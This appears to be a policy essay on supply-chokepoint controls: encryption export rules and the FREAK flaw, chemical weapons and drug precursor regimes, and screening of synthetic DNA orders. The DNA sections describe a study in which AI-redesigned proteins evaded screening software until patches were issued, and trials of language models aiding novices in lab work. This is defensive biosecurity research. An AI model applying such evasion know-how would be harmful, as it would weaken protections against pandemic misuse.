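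These defaults were often weak, even for Americans. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops, but far more people used the downloadable version, which had only 40-bit encryption. Microsoft planned to ship Windows NT 4 worldwide with 40-bit encryption as the default. American customers could install stronger encryption, but the committee expected that many would not. It concluded that the controls had significantly slowed the use of encryption around the world.

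It is much less clear how far the controls slowed the use of encryption by the people American intelligence most wanted to monitor. Major powers developed their own encryption, and the committee said that some foreign targets were already using practically unbreakable methods. Smaller states, companies and ordinary criminals were more likely to rely on commercial products. Only people with access to classified records could judge how much useful intelligence the delay produced.

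Other causes kept encryption rare too. The committee noted that few people used it even in the United States, where strong products were legal, and attributed this to some mixture of export rules and indifference to security. Experience after 2000 supports indifference as an explanation, because most web pages still loaded without encryption until about 2017. The export controls probably delayed default encryption by several years in the 1990s, but they can't explain most of the delay after 2000.

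Encryption initially hindered police less than they had feared. Blaze cites official figures for 2010, when investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps and it never stopped them getting the evidence. They could often get an unencrypted copy from a computer instead. Those figures cover only criminal wiretaps and predate popular messaging services encrypting every conversation by default.

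The delay also left legitimate users exposed. Burglars apparently copied computer files at a multinational company's office in China. The National Research Council reports that export rules had hampered the company's efforts to encrypt the files because a Chinese firm owned the site. Some websites removed encryption from their copies of Kerberos, a program that verifies users' identities, to avoid breaking the rules.

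### Weak keys that stayed in use

Some of the damage lasted much longer than the policy. Two computers setting up a secure connection usually begin with a different kind of encryption, which lets them agree on a secret key without having shared one beforehand. It needs much longer keys, and the 1992 rules limited these to 512 bits in exported mass-market software. Programmers added "export" modes so that American servers could still communicate with foreign customers' browsers. After 2000 nobody needed these modes, but they remained in many programs and servers because removing old features can break compatibility and leaving them in seemed harmless.

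In March 2015 a team including researchers at INRIA, where Doligez had broken the 40-bit key twenty years earlier, announced a flaw called FREAK. An attacker who could interfere with a connection could push some modern browsers and servers into using the old export mode without either side noticing. By then anyone could break that mode's 512-bit keys with about $100 of rented computing time. The NSA's public website was among those affected. Two months later researchers announced Logjam, a similar weakness in another method of agreeing on keys, which affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. Companies fixed both with software updates, fifteen years after the government had lifted most of the restrictions.

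### Disputes over lawful access in 2025 and 2026

Governments now put more effort into getting access to users' data through the companies that run messaging and storage services. There are few of these companies, and they have offices and customers that a government can threaten. The main argument is over end-to-end encryption, in which only users' devices hold the keys, so the company cannot read the messages.

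In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read iCloud accounts, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest protection for stored data from British customers. Britain later narrowed its demand to users in the United Kingdom, and Apple challenged that too (Constantin (2026), *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). A tribunal confirmed in November 2026 that the order existed, but it will not hear arguments about whether it is lawful until 2027. The government argues that a judge can already authorise a search of a criminal's home and that the same should apply online (Martin (2026), *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*).

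Canada's Senate passed a lawful access bill by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December 2026. It first rejected an amendment that would have stopped the government from using part of the bill to make companies decrypt data or weaken encryption (Geist, *I Obviously Believe It Can*, 2026). The bill then went back to the House of Commons. The government says Canada is the only G7 country without a lawful access law, while technology companies have warned that they might withdraw some services (The Korea Times, *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access*, 2026).

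In 2022, the European Commission proposed letting authorities order companies to scan private messages for child sexual abuse material, even on end-to-end encrypted services. The European Parliament wants to exempt those services. Negotiations resumed on 2 December 2026, a day after more than 600 scientists published a letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to TechRadar's *Chat Control*. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British child protection charity, thinks scanning only individual suspects is not enough because the abuse is so widespread.

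## Chemical precursors: nerve agents and methamphetamine compared

A precursor is a chemical used to make another chemical. People can copy encryption software freely, but each batch of a nerve agent or a drug uses up precursors, so the maker has to keep buying them. Governments control precursors both to prevent chemical weapons and to reduce the supply of illegal drugs. Many of these chemicals also have large civilian uses. Governments use similar methods for both purposes, including export licences, company records and advance notice of shipments, but the results have been very different.

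### The Australia Group

Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents in its 1980–1988 war with Iran. A UN investigation found that precursors and equipment had come from several Western states, as Brockmann recounts in *The Australia Group at 40* (2025). In 1985 Australia brought together 15 countries and the European Commission to coordinate their export controls. The Australia Group now has 42 member states plus the European Union.

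The group has no treaty and decides by consensus. Its members keep five common lists, which cover chemical weapons precursors, chemical manufacturing equipment, biological equipment, human and animal pathogens, and plant pathogens. It added biological agents after materials had reached weapons programmes in the early 1990s, according to the Australian foreign ministry's page *Australia Group Secretariat*. Each government decides on its own licences, but members tell one another about refusals and follow a "no undercut" policy, which discourages them from approving a sale that another member has refused. They can also block the export of an unlisted item if they suspect the buyer wants it for weapons.

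Unlike CoCom, the group has no single adversary, and its lists apply to terrorists as well as states. Neither Russia nor China belongs to it. China has led criticism of such groups at the UN, where many developing countries see them as self-selected clubs that restrict peaceful trade. Only Mexico and India have joined since 2007, although the chemical industry has spread well beyond the group's members. It is therefore a growing problem that buyers can find suppliers outside the group. A 2004 Security Council resolution partly addresses this by requiring every state to have its own export controls.

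### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. The treaty bans everyone from making, holding or using chemical weapons, so it has no privileged group like the NPT's five nuclear states. It defines any toxic chemical as a weapon if someone intends to use it as one.

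For routine checks, the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of these in total, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Governments declare the plants that make or use scheduled chemicals above certain amounts, along with many other chemical plants that could be converted to make weapons.

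The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the declared plants. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic disrupted travel, it carried out 241 industry inspections on a total budget of about €70 million, less than half of what the IAEA now spends on nuclear verification. Roughly 5,000 plants were open to inspection, so at that rate inspectors would visit the average plant about once every 20 years, although they went more often to those with the most dangerous chemicals. Inspections on that scale can show whether a declaration is broadly honest, but they are unlikely to catch a plant that misuses its equipment for a few weeks.

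The stronger tool for suspected cheating is the challenge inspection, in which any member can demand a search of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state can shield unrelated secrets but cannot refuse the search, and the OPCW's executive council can block it only by a three-quarters vote of its members within 12 hours. Yet no member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. A search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, and the accused might demand one in return.

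The convention's clearest success is disarmament. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, most of it Russian and American. Inspectors watched its destruction, which the United States completed in July 2023, 16 years after the original deadline.

### Aum Shinrikyo, Syria and Novichok

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and sending more than 5,000 to hospital. The cult's earlier attack in Matsumoto had killed eight. Aum was rich, employed trained chemists and had built its own factory. It could buy what it needed inside Japan, so export controls did not apply, and the Chemical Weapons Convention had not yet taken effect.

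The attack shows that a private group can make a nerve agent, but that making and using one effectively is hard. The sarin was of poor quality and the attackers spread it badly, so far fewer people died than the cult intended. Police had found chemical traces near the cult's compound months earlier, but held back partly because Japanese law gave religious bodies strong protection. Tighter precursor rules might have helped, as might earlier police action on the evidence. The convention now obliges its members to make chemical weapons a crime for everyone on their territory.

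The controls failed in a different way in Syria, which built a large arsenal while the Australia Group was operating. Syrian forces killed hundreds of people with sarin near Damascus in August 2013. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. But in 2017 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW blamed the government for a sarin attack that had killed more than 80 people that year in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia then vetoed an extension of the team's work.

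Investigators also found that Syrian forces had repeatedly dropped chlorine, which water companies use as a disinfectant. Using it as a weapon breaks the convention, but chlorine is in none of the three schedules because it is too widely used to control. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might have been involved in his chemical weapons programme, far more than he had declared. The control regime had removed most of a hostile state's arsenal during a civil war, which is a large achievement, but it could not establish that nothing was left.

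Novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret, exposed the weakness of relying on declared stocks. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes in September 2017. Less than six months later, somebody in the English city of Salisbury poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, with a Novichok agent. He survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded bottle of it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement. An assassin needs so little of the agent that factory inspections could not be expected to find it.

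The Novichok agents were not on the schedules in 2018. Members added them in 2019, the first change to the schedules since the treaty was written. In February 2020 the Australia Group added 22 related precursors to its own list, bringing it to 87 chemicals. That August someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and the OPCW identified a similar agent that was still not on the schedules. The poisoning was illegal anyway because the treaty bans weapons by their purpose, but routine checks rely on lists of chemicals, which a chemist can get around by using unlisted ones.

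### The 1995 shutdown of two methamphetamine suppliers

Makers of the addictive stimulant methamphetamine in the United States relied on ingredients of ordinary cold medicines, and only large factories can produce those ingredients. In May 1995 the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) shut down two companies that appear to have supplied more than half of the precursors for the country's methamphetamine. A law passed shortly before let the agency revoke a distributor's registration without proving criminal intent.

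In *The War on Drugs* (2009), the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia used the shutdown as a natural experiment, comparing monthly figures from before and after it, mainly for California. They took price and purity data from the DEA's records of drug purchases, and the other measures from hospitals, treatment centres, police, and drug tests of arrestees. They found the following changes.

| Measure | Change after the shutdown |
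|---|---|
| Price of a gram | Rose from $30 to $100 |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% |
| Amphetamine-related treatment admissions | Fell 35% |
| Methamphetamine use among people under arrest | Fell 55% |
| Felony arrests for methamphetamine | Fell 50% |
| Property and violent crime | No substantial fall |

The price returned to its old level within four months. Purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months.

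Coincidence is an unlikely explanation, even though this is a before-and-after comparison of a single event. The changes were abrupt and very large, use had been rising until then, and several independent sets of records changed together. Other researchers found that arrests in California for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change at that time. The lack of any clear fall in crime is more surprising, since officials often justify drug enforcement as a way to reduce theft and violence. Methamphetamine may have caused less of that crime than they had assumed, or the users who committed most of it may not have cut back.

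Dobkin and Nicosia thought this was probably the largest supply shock in any illegal drug market in the United States. In a passage that Shostack quotes in *It's hard to change a market*, they attributed the success to a highly concentrated market for the inputs and warned that it might be hard to repeat with cocaine or heroin.

### Later controls on methamphetamine

*Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) reports that each federal law left some products exempt and that methamphetamine producers switched to those. By the early 2000s many small laboratories were using cold medicines from ordinary shops. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 American states limited how much of these medicines a customer could buy and made shops keep them out of customers' reach. Most of these states also required buyers to show identification.

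Because the states acted at different times, Dobkin and colleagues could compare those that already had a law with those that did not. The laws cut the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36% and domestic production by about 25%, but the researchers found no rise in price and no change in arrests or in positive drug tests among workers and hospital patients. Imports from Mexico were increasing at the time and probably made up the difference. The laws did some good, because home laboratories are dangerous and leave toxic waste, but they burdened millions of people with colds and did not measurably reduce drug use.

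Mississippi went further in 2010 and required a prescription. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker compared the state with a weighted average of other states whose trends had been similar before the law. They found no effect on methamphetamine prices and concluded that such laws can reduce the number of small laboratories while production moves elsewhere.

Controls on wholesalers worked better than controls on shops. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviews twelve studies by a team under James Cunningham (not the Cunningham who studied Mississippi), covering 26 American, Canadian and Mexican measures against methamphetamine, cocaine and heroin. The three American federal laws aimed at methamphetamine wholesalers preceded large falls in purity and hospital admissions, while the four aimed at shops had little or no effect. In 2007 Mexico closed one company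 that it accused of illegally importing precursors. Admissions for methamphetamine treatment then fell by 48% in Texas and 56% in Mexico. A complete Mexican ban the following year had much less effect.

Some of these effects apparently lasted up to eight years, much longer than the 18 months in California. Giommoni finds the results for American methamphetamine in the 1990s convincing but has doubts about many of the others. The studies report that American cocaine became more expensive and weaker as soon as new chemical rules took effect, although cocaine takes 18 to 24 months to get from Colombian fields to American streets. Colombia had also changed its anti-drug strategy shortly before one of these rules took effect. The team used different start dates for the Mexican controls in different studies. In Canada, hospital admissions rose by about 20% after two of the controls. The eight-year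 figure is therefore weaker evidence than the California study, though it is a reason not to assume every shortage ends quickly.

### Substitution by uncontrolled chemicals

By 2025 illegal methamphetamine in the United States was more than 90% pure, a researcher told the US Sentencing Commission (2025). That is about as pure as before the 1995 shutdown. Large Mexican organisations now make most of the American supply and buy chemicals on an industrial scale. American agents seized more than 300,000 kilograms of methamphetamine precursors from two ships sailing from Shanghai to Mexico, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Operation Hydra' nets largest meth seizure in US history*.

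A UN convention of 1988 requires its 191 members to control listed precursors, and the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) monitors compliance. The convention's list had 51 chemicals by the end of 2024, according to INCB's *Precursors* (2025). In the previous year governments had used INCB's alert system to report more than 500 incidents involving 147 different chemicals, of which only 18 were under international control. This share shows that traffickers have many alternatives to the listed chemicals, but it does not measure the volume of trade, because officials choose which incidents to report.

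Some of these alternatives are "designer precursors", which chemists create to get round the rules and which usually have no legitimate use. Banning one costs honest companies nothing, but suppliers can then introduce a closely related chemical. The UN has responded by controlling whole families, including 16 related chemicals in December 2024. The European Union added nine more precursors to its controls in 2026, according to DB Recovery Resources' *EU controls 9 drug precursors* (2026).

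The system also depends on governments that often do not take part. Only 81 of the 191 members sent their annual data to the INCB by the 2024 deadline, and 26 had sent none for at least ten years. Where governments do cooperate, an exporting country can notify the importing country before a cargo leaves. *UN drug alert stops shipment that could have made 1.6 billion lethal* (Mishra, 2026) reports that these notifications recently helped block chemicals that could have made up to 1.6 billion potentially lethal doses of the opioid fentanyl.

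Fentanyl may also provide the best recent evidence that precursor controls can work. American deaths from it rose about 25-fold in 15 years, peaked in 2023, and fell by more than a third by the end of 2024. *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?*, a paper in *Science*, combines government data from the United States and Canada with Reddit discussions. It concludes that the drug became scarcer, possibly because of action by the Chinese government. Driscoll's *Study* (2026), a summary by the University of Maryland, adds that deaths fell in Canada at about the same time despite its very different drug policies. The decline has lasted longer than experts expected.

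The Chinese role is still an inference. Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* lists rival explanations, including help for drug users and the possibility that many people at greatest risk had already died. The Canadian figures do not rule out the last explanation, because the two epidemics had also grown in parallel. But it is harder to explain the reports of scarcity by these earlier deaths, since fewer customers should have left more of the drug for each remaining user.

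### Whether demand or the chokepoint explains the difference

The chokepoint was narrower for methamphetamine in 1995 than it has been for nerve agents. Two companies supplied most of the drug's precursors, while chemical firms in dozens of countries can make precursors for the weapons. But methamphetamine has a mass market with daily cash sales, whereas only a few states and very few private groups have tried to get nerve agents.

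| Case | Supply of precursors | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| American methamphetamine, 1995 | Two companies had more than half | Many paying users | Use fell by about half, then largely recovered within 18 months |
| Cold medicine laws, 2004 to 2006 | Thousands of shops, and producers in Mexico | Many paying users | Fewer laboratories, no measurable change in use |
| Nerve agents since 1985 | Companies in dozens of countries | A few states and groups | Few new programmes, occasional attacks |

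Demand was roughly the same in the two methamphetamine cases, but the concentration of supply was very different, which probably explains why the first action had a large immediate effect and the second had almost none on use. Demand explains the recovery better. At $100 a gram instead of $30, a dealer who could still find a kilogram would receive $70,000 more for it. A shortage therefore makes supplying the drug more profitable, as it does for smuggling AI chips. Nobody earns a comparable reward for replacing a lost supplier of nerve agent precursors, because there are no regular customers.

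Nerve agents are also harder to make and more dangerous to handle than methamphetamine, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of demand. Iraq, Syria and Aum Shinrikyo are more informative cases, because all three badly wanted chemical weapons and got them. Iraq bought much of what it needed before exporters coordinated their controls, and Aum bought its chemicals in Japan, so only Syria was a real test of the Australia Group. These cases also leave out any government that gave up because it could not get the chemicals, since such a failure might never become public. On balance, they suggest that export controls make a determined state's programme slower and more expensive but rarely stop it.

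Mass demand gives suppliers a strong incentive to get round a chokepoint, but how long this takes depends on what alternatives they have and whether governments keep closing them off. The fentanyl shortage seems to have lasted well over a year, even though millions of people still wanted opioids after 2023 and producers had other chemicals and methods available.

Leaving a profitable illegal drug market in place may also make it easier to build weapons in secret. Peterson and colleagues argue that weapons makers could use the drug trade's money and smuggling routes, and they raise the possibility of legalising drugs to remove this infrastructure. They do not show that weapons makers have relied on it, and legalisation would itself have large effects on health.

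### The norm against chemical weapons

The norm against chemical weapons, rather than control of precursors, may explain why so few states have them. Governments promised not to use gas in war in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, decades before anyone coordinated export controls. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless built enormous stockpiles, so the early norm did little to stop states from making the weapons. They later agreed to destroy those stockpiles, and a shortage of precursors cannot explain that decision because both could still produce as much as they liked.

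Low military value is a rival explanation. Gas depends on the weather, and trained troops have masks and protective suits. States with nuclear weapons or accurate missiles give up little when they renounce it. Iraq and Syria found chemical weapons most useful against people with little protection, which fits this account. But Syria and Russia both denied responsibility for attacks that investigators or other governments attributed to them, and governments would have less reason to deny using a weapon that was merely ineffective. Violating the norm evidently has consequences that governments want to avoid, even if those consequences are sometimes too weak to prevent use.

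Norms and demand are hard to separate, because a strong norm reduces the number of governments that want the weapon. How much a norm reduces demand depends on who the buyers are. The 1988 drug convention has 191 members, almost as many as the Chemical Weapons Convention, so governments formally agree about both. But the governments that accept the norm against chemical weapons are also the main potential buyers, whereas the buyers of methamphetamine are private individuals, who don't want the drug any less because their government signed a treaty.

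## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A laboratory can order DNA by entering the sequence it needs on a company's website. The company joins four kinds of chemical units, called nucleotides, in that order and posts the finished molecule to the laboratory. Researchers use made-to-order DNA to develop vaccines, gene therapies and diagnostic tests, but someone could also use it to make a dangerous virus, since a virus is essentially a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell. In 2002 scientists in New York State made working poliovirus from its published sequence and commercially available DNA, without using any live virus. One of them said the work was meant as a warning, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026).

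Someone making nerve agents has to keep buying precursors, but a virus copies itself, so a DNA company may get only one chance to refuse a dangerous order. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but, unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, created no international inspectorate that could catch what the company misses. Separate national rules cover laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens.

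### Why synthetic DNA is a chokepoint

Long strands of DNA are hard to make without errors, and most laboratories buy them. About 200 companies worldwide sell DNA long enough to hold a gene, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026). A third of them are in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union. Staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, wrote the essay. With research partners, they compared more than 200 other points where a government might intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising.

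Two hundred DNA companies is far more than the two that supplied most American methamphetamine precursors in 1995, but far fewer than the shops that sold cold medicine. The third condition for central control is not met at all, because nobody knows in advance who might want to start an epidemic. The order itself partly makes up for this, since a DNA company can read exactly which sequence the customer wants and ask why, while an order for pipettes gives the seller no clue to the buyer's plans.

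Lack of skill has been the other main barrier. Sentinel Bio helped pay for a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Access to mid-2025 language models gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, but the novices who had it did better than the control group on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Models have improved considerably since then. As they make skill less of a barrier, controlling materials becomes more important.

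### How a company screens an order

Companies screen both the customer and the sequence. Staff check that the customer is who they claim to be, and may look up their institution, their publications and any sanctions against them. Software compares the order with a database of "sequences of concern", stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, an expert works out what the sequence is and asks what the customer intends to do with it, since a vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. The company then fills or refuses the order, and may report a suspicious customer to the police.

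Deciding what belongs in the database is hard. In 2004 the US Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, but defined it so broadly that the ban arguably covered the virus used in smallpox vaccine. DNA companies worried that they might accidentally help commit a serious felony. For nearly two decades companies and advisers asked governments to specify which sequences to control, but no government did so in enough detail. In 2024 an industry and research consortium began writing its own standard, and it has since sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk.

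### From voluntary rules to federal policy

Companies started screening before any government asked them to. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the American firm Blue Heron tested software that compared orders with the genomes of pathogens already under federal control. In 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* had a small fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London, which embarrassed the industry into doing more. Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium that summer and agreed with the FBI on how to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

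In 2009 the companies disagreed about how much screening they could afford. A group of German firms favoured a code under which human experts would review the closest matches. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed an automatic comparison with a fixed list, which was faster and cheaper but would catch less. Critics objected, and the two companies dropped the idea within months. In November they joined three others to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose members agree to screen sequences and customers.

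Many experts at the time preferred voluntary rules. *Double-Edged DNA*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argued that regulations take a long time to write and are hard to change when the technology does. The US health department (HHS) took the same approach in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), which recommended screening but did not require it. This voluntary guidance was also slow to change. HHS did not replace it until it issued the *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), which added advice for customers and others who handle the material.

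The White House science office (OSTP) introduced the first real penalty for not screening. Its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) would require anyone with federal money for life sciences research to buy from companies that screened. The requirement was due to start on 26 April 2025, with stricter standards to follow on 13 October 2026. But on 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement was 15 months late, and in the meantime companies were unsure what they had to do. In early October 2026 the stricter standards were still scheduled, but the government had not issued the guidance it had promised on how to meet them (Ram, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

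The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6) finally appeared on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main duties. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the 2024 framework, companies only had to state that they screened. Now NIST, the US standards agency, will maintain the list of concern, approve the screening software and test suppliers. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from new funding for up to five years, even if only one researcher was at fault.

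The table shows where the main rules stood at the start of December 2026.

| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States, federally funded research | NSTM-6 | Phasing in, with full force in October 2027 |
| United States, all suppliers | Bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Not passed |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary |
| European Union | Biotech Act, proposed in December 2025 | Adoption expected in 2027 |
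| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled over its rules on genetic modification |
| China | No national screening rule | Some large companies screen voluntarily |

S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would have the Commerce Department require every gene synthesis provider to screen orders, whoever its customers are. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, sponsored it in January 2026. The EU proposal would also cover every seller and allow fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026). The British government has called mandatory screening a priority but has not imposed it.

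American rules affect foreign DNA companies because customers in the United States buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. IFP spoke to a German company that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to remain eligible for American grants. Foreign DNA companies can therefore gain business by screening, whereas foreign firms that complied with CoCom's embargo lost business.

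### The evidence on performance

No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon, so researchers have no real attempts to count and must judge screening by placing test orders. A 2025 study suggested that many companies had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate checks, but its methods were hotly disputed. The IFP essay says that several unpublished studies, including one its writers worked on, support the general finding, and that some companies that claimed to screen did not do it well enough. Keeping the details secret is sensible because they would help an attacker, but it prevents outsiders from checking the claims. Regular testing by NIST would be a better basis for judgement than anything available so far.

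Screening software has had one thorough public test. A team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign proteins of concern on a computer and ran the designs through four screening systems, which missed some of them. The team privately told the software's developers, who had released patches by the time *Science* published the study in October 2025 (Hindustan Times, *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*). The patched tools caught an average of about 97% of the designs that the researchers thought most likely to work. The researchers never showed that any of the designs would be dangerous, and later laboratory work on harmless proteins found that similar redesigns often lost their function.

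The repair went well partly because there were only a few developers to tell. But it protects only the companies that install the updates, and the models that design proteins have continued to improve. Each further round of testing and repair will need funding.

Even good software achieves little if few companies use it. Suppose companies that screen catch 90% of the dangerous orders they receive. If 20% of companies screen, a dangerous order sent to a random company is caught 18% of the time. If 80% screen, it is caught 72% of the time. IFP and the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande built a more elaborate model that also includes deterrence and arrest. In that model, patchy screening has almost no benefit, but the benefit rises quickly once more than half of companies take part. IFP's target is 80% participation by 2030.

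They compare this with LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in American cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which cars were protected. The comparison may be too optimistic. Car thieves steal repeatedly for modest rewards, so a small extra risk of arrest on each theft adds up, but someone willing to cause a pandemic needs to succeed only once and may care much less about prison. The model's results also depend on guesses about how often such people would be deterred.

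### What weakens the chokepoint

A company that doesn't screen saves money and may win the orders that others refuse. Jason Gammack, who runs a DNA synthesis company, calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. NSTM-6 weakens the incentive not to screen, since federally funded bodies make up roughly three-quarters of the American customer base, by one estimate in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. But a supplier that sells only to private customers can ignore the policy. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that many suppliers in poorer countries have no screening mandate.

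Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the customer's own laboratory, could weaken this chokepoint more in the long run. A supplier that ships DNA sees every sequence a laboratory orders, but the maker of a benchtop machine may see only the original sale. There are few of these machines so far, but they are getting better at making longer strands. If they became as common as other laboratory equipment, controls would have to cover thousands of laboratories instead of about 200 companies. Controls on supercomputers became impractical in a similar way once dealers sold fast workstations.

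A synthesiser, unlike a workstation, can be built to check what its owner asks for. NSTM-6 requires new machines to refuse any job not authorised by an approved screening system, and allows limited offline use under conditions NIST has verified. IFP's *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* argues that modern cryptography makes screening possible even on machines with no network connection. Machines already in laboratories are exempt, and the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require it. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of an article in *Science*, reports that this gap worries Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University. In November 2026 the staff of Sentinel Bio knew of nobody working full-time on securing these machines (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

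NIST may be a weak point, because it has to write standards, approve software and test suppliers within about a year, and the policy makes all of this "subject to the availability of funding". The policy is also easier to undo than a law, since a later president could revoke it, as happened in effect to the 2024 framework.

### What screening costs

The cost of screening matters more as DNA gets cheaper. The poliovirus project of 2002 cost $300,000, but the equivalent material would now cost less than $1,000. Screening hasn't become cheaper at the same rate, because people do the difficult part. Gronvall told KPBS (2019) that each near match takes the time of a highly paid employee.

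Comparing sequences costs very little, since several good programs are free. Checking customers is more expensive. One study put the cost at $14.04 per customer for a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, which was at least as accurate. A typical order for gene-length DNA costs $70 to $210, so a manual check adds 7 to 20% to a new customer's first order, and an AI-assisted one adds less than 2%. Returning customers cost less to check, since the company can keep the result. These figures don't include the delays and refused orders that Gammack also complains of.

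Small companies feel the cost of screening most because they have fewer orders to spread it over, and the IFP essay says that manual checks put some of them off screening altogether. Mehta and Hopkins warn that regulation could entrench the largest firms, which can most easily afford compliance staff. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, think a uniform rule would help small firms, because free tools are available and competitors could no longer undercut them by skipping the checks. Both could be right, depending on whether a small company can comply with a free tool or has to pay for audits as well. Many companies have asked for a mandate, which is unusual for an industry. Responsible firms want one largely so that their competitors have to bear the same costs.

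The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated that mandatory screening in the UK would return £3.50 to society for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year. That implies costs of about £60 million a year and benefits of about £210 million. The costs are fairly easy to estimate, but the benefits depend on how likely a man-made pandemic is and how much screening would reduce that risk, and nobody has good data on either. If the true risk reduction were less than about 30% of what the think tank assumed, the policy would cost more than it saved.

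### Detection, clean air and vaccines

Screening is meant to stop an attacker from getting the material. The alternative, which Buterin's d/acc favours, is to limit the damage from an outbreak, whoever starts it. City laboratories can look for pathogens in sewage, building owners can clean indoor air, and many companies can develop vaccines, all without one authority deciding who may buy DNA. In 2022, for example, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before any case of paralysis appeared, and health officials offered booster doses to the city's children aged one to nine.

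Air cleaning has some of the best experimental evidence. At a hospital in Lima, Peru, Rod Escombe and colleagues (2009) fitted ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling of a ward for patients with HIV and tuberculosis, with fans to mix the air. They piped air from the ward to guinea pigs, which catch tuberculosis easily. One group breathed air from days when the lamps were on, and another breathed air from days when they were off. Over about a year and a half, 35% of the lamps-off group became infected, compared with 9.5% of the lamps-on group, a reduction of 73%.

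A reduction of that size could end some outbreaks. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, cutting transmission by 73% lowers the number to about 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. If each would infect twelve, as with a disease about as contagious as measles, the number falls only to about 3.2, and the outbreak keeps growing. However, the experiment measured only infection from the air of a single ward, and people also infect each other at home and at close range. To get close to 73% across a whole city, owners would have to fit and maintain lamps in a great many buildings, and most of the benefit would go to people other than the owners. Nielsen's objection to d/acc, that markets supply too little of such protection, therefore applies fully here.

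Defence has advantages over screening. It works against natural epidemics and laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and nobody has to identify the attacker or inspect anyone's research. Clean air would also reduce colds and flu every winter, so the money would not be wasted if no attack came. Gronvall supports screening but sees it as one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and preparing hospitals.

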